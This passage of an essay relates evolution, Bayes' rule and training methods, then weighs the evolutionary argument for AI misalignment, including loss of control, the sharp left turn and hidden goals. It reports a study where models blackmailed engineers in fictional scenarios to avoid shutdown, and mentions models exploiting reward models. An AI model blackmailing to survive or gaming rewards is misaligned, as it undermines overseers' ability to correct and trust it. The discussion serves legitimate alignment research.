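Grimmer calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative" and asks which training algorithms could describe an actual evolving population. His model assumes asexual reproduction and fitness that does not depend on the mix of types. It follows one lineage within a larger population and, at each step, narrows that lineage to a smaller group picked at random. Stochastic gradient descent can describe such a population if one adds noise whose variance is the mutation variance minus the change in learning rate. Adam cannot, because its momentum keeps it moving where fitness is flat, and selection cannot move a population there. Grimmer therefore alters Adam so that momentum only amplifies the current slope, and the altered version still solves a standard test problem.

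This standard is stricter than Frank's, but an efficient optimizer and a random walk can both count as faithful simulations of evolution under it. Recovering the whole population requires many lineages, each weighted by the fitness it has accumulated, whereas a developer who trains one network follows only one lineage. Grimmer points out that his definition also allows lineages with no internal variation, which change at random while selection acts only through the weights.

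### The closest match among gradient methods

The continuous replicator equation does have an exact counterpart, Fisher-Rao natural gradient descent. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures distance. The Fisher-Rao metric, which biologists also know as the Shahshahani metric, gives a small change in shares the squared length

Σ (Δxᵢ)² / xᵢ

so the same change in share counts as a longer move for a rare type than for a common one. If fitnesses are fixed, the replicator equation is steepest ascent of mean fitness under this metric. For two types with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and growth rates of 1 and 2, the fitter type's share rises at a rate of 0.09. Under the ordinary measure of distance, steepest ascent would raise it at a rate of 0.5, and would do the same if the type were absent.

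The difference affects neural networks because many of them choose among options by giving each a score and turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose one option has a fitness of 2 and the other a fitness of 1. Under the replicator equation, the log odds of the better option rise at a rate of 1, whatever its current probability. Under ordinary gradient ascent on the scores, they rise at a rate of 0.5 when the options are equally likely, but only 0.02 when the better one has a probability of 1 percent. A good option that starts out rare therefore gains probability much more slowly than under selection or Bayesian updating.

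Natural gradient descent removes this difference, but for a whole network it needs a table with a row and a column for every parameter. That is impractical for large models, so developers usually use approximations or simpler methods such as Adam, which match the replicator equation less closely.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

One common training objective has a solution in exactly the form of Bayes' rule. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model's probability distribution over answers and π is the new one, the objective is

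average reward − β D(π‖π₀)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting model is the prior and the exponentiated reward plays the part of the likelihood, or of fitness. The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z − β D(π‖π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as inference.

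Suppose the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the ideal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 10, they stay close to the starting values, at 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets more than 99.9 percent. With no penalty, it gets 100 percent, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

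The types here are answers, not networks or parameter settings, and the formula describes only the ideal result. Training still adjusts one set of parameters by gradient steps, and the network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. Developers can instead leave the parameters unchanged, draw many answers from the starting model and resample them in proportion to exponentiated reward. This method is closer to selection than gradient training is, because it is the resampling step of a particle filter.

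The Bayesian description also needs qualifying, because the reward is not the probability of any observation and the developer chooses β. Korbak and colleagues treat the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward as the evidence. But if the reward is a poor measure of what people want, the ideal distribution will be a poor match for what they want too. Korbak and colleagues also note that reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, have weaknesses that language models can exploit.

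They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in some experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The formula implies this pattern when the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, because the ideal gain in reward at divergence D is then s√(2D). But this explains the experiments only if training passes close to the ideal solutions for progressively weaker penalties, which gradient steps do not guarantee.

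In practice, the penalty may matter less than the choice of when to stop training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit. It also cites a finding that penalties increase the measured reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports that many developers now leave the penalty out. Without it, the ideal solution would be a model that gives only the best-rewarded answers. Training normally stops well before that, so the starting model still matters, but the Bayesian formula no longer determines how much.

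### Training the same model both ways

Recent experiments compare selection with gradient training on full-sized language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes a method that makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and scores the results. It then shifts the original model's parameters toward the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the rest. The copies don't survive to the next round or exchange parameters, so evolution strategies resemble natural selection only loosely, but they do learn by trial and error without computing a gradient.

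Hoy and colleagues compare this method with GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning that makes answers more likely if they score above the average for the same question. They train a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension (BoolQ). The first four rows below give accuracy after 300 rounds of evolution strategies or a full GRPO run on a single task. The last four are for models trained on all four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds of evolution strategies per task.

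| Measure | Starting model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| Length of the total parameter change | – | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Parameters left almost unchanged | – | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

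The two methods learn the tasks about equally well but change the model very differently. Over the sequence of tasks, evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, in an almost perpendicular direction. The model trained with evolution strategies lost 3.7 points on general knowledge, while the one trained with GRPO gained 0.8, although the evolution strategies model was better at following instructions. In a single run with a smaller Llama model, evolution strategies raised Countdown accuracy to 37.4 percent, but it fell to 20.3 percent after training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 37.8 to 40.3 percent after the same three tasks. The size of such side effects varied a lot between runs.

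Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the task, so selection by score cannot correct random movement along them. The expected squared length of the walk is α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075 and N = 30, this predicts lengths of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. By their formula for a constant slope, less than one part in 100 million of a step's squared length lies along the gradient. The model still learns because the small part along the gradient accumulates, while most of the rest does little harm. Blends of the two trained models perform about as well as the originals, which suggests that both lie on the same broad plateau of good solutions.

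This is consistent with the proofs that selection follows the gradient on average, since more copies would reduce the noise. But each round would need about 230,000 copies instead of 30 for the random part of the change alone to be as short as GRPO's whole change after the first task. At practical population sizes, nearly all of the change to the model is noise, which can affect abilities that the training never tested.

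## Whether the equivalence supports the alignment argument from evolution

Natural selection favored traits that led to more descendants, yet many people use contraception, and hardly anyone eats or falls in love to spread their genes. The argument from evolution treats this as a precedent for AI. If selection for genetic fitness produced creatures who want other things, training a system to do what its developers want may produce a system that pursues something else. A second form of the argument adds that human abilities grew enormously in a short time. The abilities of AI systems may make a similar jump, and their alignment, or how well their aims match what developers intend, may not keep up. An equation that covers both selection and learning might seem to strengthen both forms of the argument.

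### The two forms of the argument

The best-known proponents of this argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that even intense training on an exact target does not create a system that pursues that target in new conditions. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes the same pattern in human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not reason about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness. They still eat good food because they enjoy it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

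The two men repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why today's helpful chatbots should not reassure us, he answered with the book's comparison to human evolution. A student summary from Bucknell University (2026) describes one of the book's examples, in which an alien who knows how early humans lived tries to guess what their descendants will like to eat and never thinks of ice cream.

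The second form concerns what Soares calls the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI system will eventually become skilled in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, much as humans reached the moon without having been selected for rocket engineering. His explanation does not depend entirely on evolution. He argues that many different tasks require the same accurate ways of thinking, so training tends to produce general competence. But what a competent system uses its abilities for is a "free parameter", and training has no comparable tendency to give it its developers' goals. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, so Soares expects that earlier training to accept shutdown will fail.

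The first form can serve as a proof of possibility or as a forecast. The proof requires little similarity between evolution and training, because one case is enough to show that selecting for a result need not produce a creature that aims at it. A forecast also requires evidence that the two processes select among inner goals in similar ways, since many such goals could lead to equally good performance in training. The second form requires that whatever caused the human jump is also present in AI development, and that alignment fails when the jump comes.

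### What caused the human jump

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the cause is absent from AI development. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of this learning disappears when they die, and only the slow change in their genes carries over. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion, while selection makes one update per generation. Even if culture preserved one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

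These figures are rough, since they treat an update in a brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection. But the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If culture preserved only one part in a million, it would still be over 1,000 times faster than selection.

AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run. They do not run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. Pope cites the report on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose developers predicted some of its abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. He also cites a method with two levels of learning that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner level and got about the same performance. AI development therefore does not discard a large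 amount of learning that a future system could start keeping.

Pope does not rule out rapid progress by other routes. AI systems could gather their own training data, or they could speed up AI research, which was a prospect in 2023 and is now under way. He expects these to produce smaller jumps than the arrival of culture did, and he thinks developers can test alignment methods along the way.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) argues that these routes are very similar to culture, because people who work out how to teach others are doing much the same as AI systems that help to train AI systems. He also sees no reason why the faster process must be billions of times stronger than the slower one, since it would be enough for it to be better at the relevant tasks. He then argues that what actually happened in human history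 must count as evidence, because we would surely be less worried about AI if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and humans had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness.

In a reply posted below Mowshowitz's essay, Pope describes the disagreement in terms of likelihoods. Soares thinks the human jump would have been very unlikely unless some general feature of optimization causes such jumps. Pope thinks culture made the jump almost certain whether or not such a feature exists, and he considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible.

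Suppose we start out thinking that such a general cause is 50 percent likely to exist, and suppose that if it exists, the human jump was certain to happen. If the jump had only a 10 percent chance without the cause, observing it raises our estimate to 91 percent. If it had a 99 percent chance anyway, our estimate rises only to 50.3 percent. In both cases, a history without the jump would have reduced the estimate to zero. Mowshowitz is therefore right that human history is evidence, but his thought experiment doesn't show that the evidence is strong, and if Pope's account of culture is correct, it is very weak.

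That account leaves open what made cumulative culture possible. If a modest gain in general reasoning was enough, a modest gain in an AI system might also open up a new way to accumulate knowledge. Mowshowitz mentions one candidate, learning on one's own, which the researcher Steven Byrnes had raised. Humans can do this, as can AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. The language models of 2023 could not, but Byrnes expected later ones to gain the ability. Pope answers that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it. Good work is easy to recognize in chess or mathematical proof, where the rules determine who won or whether a step is valid. In most other fields, he expects a system's scores for its own work to drift away from real quality, so that progress stops. This is a claim about particular kinds of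 task, and researchers can test it without referring to evolution.

### What selection selected for

The argument from evolution also assumes that genetic fitness was the target of selection, as a training objective is the target of training. Some critics reply that fitness only measures how strongly selection favors a trait. Suppose a breeder who prefers pale moths has 100 moths. A color gene has two variants, and the pale one makes up 60 percent of the copies. The breeder mates all the moths with two pale copies, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, each pale copy leaves 45 descendants on average and each dark copy 32.5. The average across all copies is 40, so the replicator equation gives the pale variant's new share as 0.6 × 45 / 40, or 67.5 percent. This is correct, but it would be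 odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths' fitness rather than their paleness.

Natural selection has no fixed preference of this kind. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. On this view, selection gave humans a mixture of desires suited to varying conditions, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them. Most people still have these desires, and weighing children against other goods isn't new. Bugos and McCarthy (1984) reported that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia ended in infanticide. If human desires have stayed much the same while abilities have grown, evolution provides some evidence, though weak, that alignment can survive a gain in capability.

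Defenders of the argument answer that natural selection favored dark moths because they survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction describe its target better than any color does. They also accept that human desires have stayed the same, because the argument only needs the consequences of those desires to change. Abstract desires are especially likely to lead to new behavior. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to manufacture vaccines and eradicate smallpox only recently. An AI system could likewise keep the drives that made it helpful in training and act on them very differently once it had more options.

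This answer supports the conclusion that behavior may change in unforeseen ways when conditions change, but it does not establish that the change will be drastic. An ancient warrior, for example, would have been astonished by the eradication of a disease but would have understood why anyone wanted it. The replicator equation uses the same descendant counts whether the real target was fitness or a set of traits, so the mathematics cannot settle which it was.

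### What to compare with training

Natural selection acts on genomes, which influence how brains develop and learn, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that produce a model's behavior. A person learns to like ice cream during their lifetime, by eating it and finding it rewarding, and genes supply only the sense of reward. Pope also concludes that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system in two environments, because each person learns afresh from different experiences. It is therefore unsurprising that they behave differently, since they learned from different data.

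Mowshowitz accepts the description but is not reassured, because if values depend so much on the details of training, and developers keep changing those details to build more capable systems, those values may keep changing too. Pope replies that a system's values have to come from its training, since they have no other source. Both points can be true. Developers can use training to control a system's values, but only if they know which data lead to which values.

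*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead compares training to dog breeding, because breeders and AI developers both choose the environment and decide what to reward. Dogs evolved alongside humans for about ten thousand years, and many breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, gradient descent should do even better because it adjusts every parameter directly instead of relying on useful mutations to arise. Language models can also represent an idea such as "what my developers intend", which no dog's genome encodes.

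But the essay acknowledges that a model can understand an intention without adopting it, and describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with more devoted owners. Its main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that organisms adapt to the situations they meet and do not pursue fitness in the abstract, just as trained models do not pursue reward in the abstract. This is a fair objection to calling humans a failure, but in making it the essay accepts the modest version of the first form, that a process which selects by some measure need not produce anything that aims at that measure.

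Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares training to evolution, and what a model picks up from examples in its prompt to learning within a lifetime. Under this comparison, something like Pope's gap exists, because what a model learns in one conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends. But most of what a language model knows comes from training, whereas animals do nearly all their learning within their lifetimes. A system that kept everything it learned while in use would gain something, but this comparison gives no reason to expect a gain on the scale of human culture.

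### What the replicator equation adds

None of these writers bases their case on the identity between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human history, and Pope from the mechanisms behind it. Those who bring in mathematics, such as Buckman, mostly use a different result, that selection with very small mutations follows the gradient of fitness. Some supporters of this result think it lends a little weight to the first form of the argument, but they expect specific evidence about trained networks to outweigh it quickly. Skeptics add that researchers have learned little else about training from the comparison with evolution, such as how one standard algorithm's behavior will differ from another's, and they ask why anyone should trust the comparison only for predictions of disaster.

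The identity is even less likely to support the argument. The replicator equation has terms for each type's share and fitness, but none for what the type wants. It holds equally for bacteria, which presumably want nothing, and for hypotheses about a coin. It can describe selection among genomes exactly without describing how a brain learns to like ice cream.

It does bear on one step of the argument, through a derivation that appears in none of the works above. Suppose that types A and B behave identically in every environment that occurs during training, so that both have the same fitness f in each generation. If their shares are a and b, then after one generation

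a′ / b′ = (a f / f̄) / (b f / f̄) = a / b

The ratio stays the same through any number of generations, even if f changes in each one. Now suppose A aims at what the developers intend, B aims at something that merely coincides with it during training, and C performs badly. A and B have a fitness of 2, and C has a fitness of 1.

| Type | At the start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
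| A: intended aim | 7% | 54.6% | 69.4% |
| B: coinciding aim | 3% | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| C: performs badly | 90% | 22.0% | 0.9% |

Training raises the share of the population that performs well from 10 to 99 percent, but the ratio of A to B stays at 7 to 3. Had the ratio started at 3 to 7, the same training would have produced the same scores and left B in the majority. In Bayesian terms, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well cannot change the odds between them, so the prior determines the final ratio.

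This makes part of Soares's "free parameter" precise, but it does not support his pessimism, because the equation does not determine whether the prior favors A or B. The argument also requires an exact tie between A and B. If some training environments gave A an advantage of 1 percent per generation, the odds of A relative to B would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. Developers can therefore make progress by finding situations in which A and B would behave differently and including them in training. This is hard when the differences appear only in situations that developers cannot safely create, such as a real opportunity to escape human control.

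Mutation and chance can also change the ratio, but not because one aim is better than the other. With 10 percent mutation each way between A and B, a ratio of 7 to 3 becomes about 52 to 48 within ten generations. In a finite population with the same starting ratio and no mutation, one of the two eventually disappears, and A has a 70 percent chance of being the survivor.

Gradient descent usually has no population, so it has no shares to serve as the prior. Its counterpart to the prior is how readily training reaches one solution rather than another that scores just as well, which depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and its earlier training. Evolution's counterpart depends on which mutations arise and on how genes build a brain. To forecast AI goals from human ones, we would need to know that these two kinds of prior favor similar solutions, and we can't learn that from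 the replicator equation. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies and gradient training reached similar scores on the same model through almost perpendicular changes. This gives some reason to doubt that the two priors favor similar solutions, although the experiments measured skills rather than goals.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can study the prior directly by changing a model's earlier training and keeping its later training the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its models should behave. They trained models on these documents after the initial training on general text and before the usual training on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents described. This resembles types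 A and B, since the examples fit more than one set of values and the earlier training affected which set the model learned. Developers can also choose a model's starting point with the result in mind, which nobody could do in human evolution.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. An earlier Anthropic study had placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, where some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which is quite different from facing one themselves. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on one test that placed them in fictional dilemmas like those in the earlier study. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow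 also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

Alignment can therefore extend well beyond the training examples, and how far depends on what the examples teach. Test scores after direct training can mislead, because a model that has learned to handle only one kind of dilemma can score the same on a test of that dilemma as a model with better values.

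These findings bear more on the first form of the argument than on the second. Soares said in advance that he expected models to improve on measures of alignment before a sharp left turn, and that this would not reassure him. He points out that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this does not make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to replace its hunger with calculations about fitness. He admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as perhaps could AI systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify those thresholds beforehand but hoped to recognize them when systems reached them.
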